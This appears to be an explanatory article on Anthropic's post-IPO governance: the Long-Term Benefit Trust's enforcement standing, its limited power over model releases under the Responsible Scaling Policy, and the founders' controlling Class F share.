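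A purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue if the trustees neglect their work, so its agreement has to say who can. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) lists the voting trustees, Anthropic, the holder of the Class F share and large outside stockholders. An outside investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a full year before suing and keep that much until the case ends. The 10 percent calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any stock that trustees own.

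At the offer price, 10 percent of the Class A stock is worth roughly $100 billion. Anyone who first bought shares in the offering would also have to wait until November 2027. By comparison, a stockholder needs about $2 million in stock to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance the three interests.

If the trustees stopped meeting and kept reappointing the same passive directors, an AI safety group with $2 million in shares could not enforce the trust agreement. The parties most able to sue would be the trustees themselves, the company whose board they had elected, and the founders, who might be content with a passive trust. A lawsuit by the founders could also do harm, because they might use it to stop trustees from doing something inconvenient.

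### Can the trust stop a model release?

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. They can advise the company, but most of their power comes from choosing directors.

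Anthropic decides on releases case by case. Its Frontier Red Team first tests whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, both its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were directors chosen by the trust.

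Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy gives the trust a direct say in one situation, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little to the risk other companies' models already create. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report.

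If an Anthropic model could help attackers shut down a power grid, but a competitor's model already offered nearly as much help, Anthropic could argue that releasing its own would make little difference. The trustees could block a release that relied on this argument by refusing to approve the report. This situation could be common, because competing labs often release similar models within months of one another. However, the trust gets this power from a company policy, which is easier to rewrite than a charter.

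In other cases, the trustees would have to work through the board. They could ask the directors to order a delay and replace any trustee-elected directors who refused. The new directors would need time to understand the evidence, and by then customers might already have the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

### Protection for the mission or for the founders

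In 2023, Anthropic said it wanted its directors to have the right accountability and incentives when decisions could have consequences "far beyond Anthropic." The trust was meant to ensure that people with no financial interest in the outcome would elect most of the board, which the PBC form alone could not do.

Anthropic justifies the founders' votes differently. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It also says its plans for ending the special shares are meant to preserve flexibility if circumstances change. This reasoning does not fit perfectly with the case for the trust. If outsiders without stock are the best judges of the mission, it is odd to give so much power to seven people who each own about $20 billion in stock.

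The strongest practical argument for the founders' share is that it prevents investors from punishing the company for caution. If delaying a model by six months cut the share price by 20 percent, an investment fund could not use other stockholders' anger to win board seats. The founders might be more patient than the fund, since they started the company partly out of concern for safety.

Founder control need not be bad for investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies can more easily persuade investors to accept few or no votes, which may explain part of the difference. The figures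 also don't measure whether founders keep their promises to the public.

A less favorable interpretation is that Anthropic has ordinary founder control with a public benefit label. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, and neither company is a PBC. Anthropic differs mainly in that its trust fills four board seats. If the founders and employees can take that power away, the trust is independent only as long as they allow it to be. They may allow it a great deal of independence, since abolishing the trust would embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety.

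When Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing in June, Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter preferred its structure to OpenAI's because a large majority of investors could end the trust. Investors take less risk if they can remove trustees who seriously damage the company. But this also makes the mission less secure, because trustees whom investors can dismiss have a reason to avoid expensive decisions.

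Fried and Reiter made their assessment before the founders received the Class F share. If overriding the trust now depends on the founders and employees, outside investors have lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued. The trust is not necessarily more secure than before, because the founders may be able to organize their own employees more easily than investors could have assembled a large majority.

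Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Its membership supports his view, since the four trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, did, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A former central banker may be very good at judging executives but still have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a model is safe.

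Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, though it does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A company selling stock has good reason not to promise that it will give up revenue, because vagueness makes it harder for a stockholder to claim later that the company misled investors about its priorities.

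### What the listing changed

Outside investors lost the power to fill one board seat on their own. Before the listing, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote, which the founders control, now decides all three seats.

The listing also made the structure easier to examine. In early October, loops could only guess at the contents of the trust agreement and urged Anthropic to publish it. Three weeks later, anyone could read it in the company's filings. Anthropic's regular financial reports will help outsiders estimate how much a safety decision costs.

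Anthropic also has more money to pay for a delay. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after expenses. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing power, fall due in the 12 months after September 30, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. Sharma argues that before companies approve a launch, they should work out whether they can afford a 90-day delay. By this rough measure Anthropic could afford one, although it might lose customers to competitors and its employees' stock might fall in value.

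By early December, the stock had traded for only about two weeks. The trustees have not yet publicly removed a director, the founders have not publicly split over how to vote their share, and no court has interpreted the trust agreement. The hardest case would arise if the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model and the founders did not. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, employees with much of their wealth in Anthropic's stock could then decide which side won.
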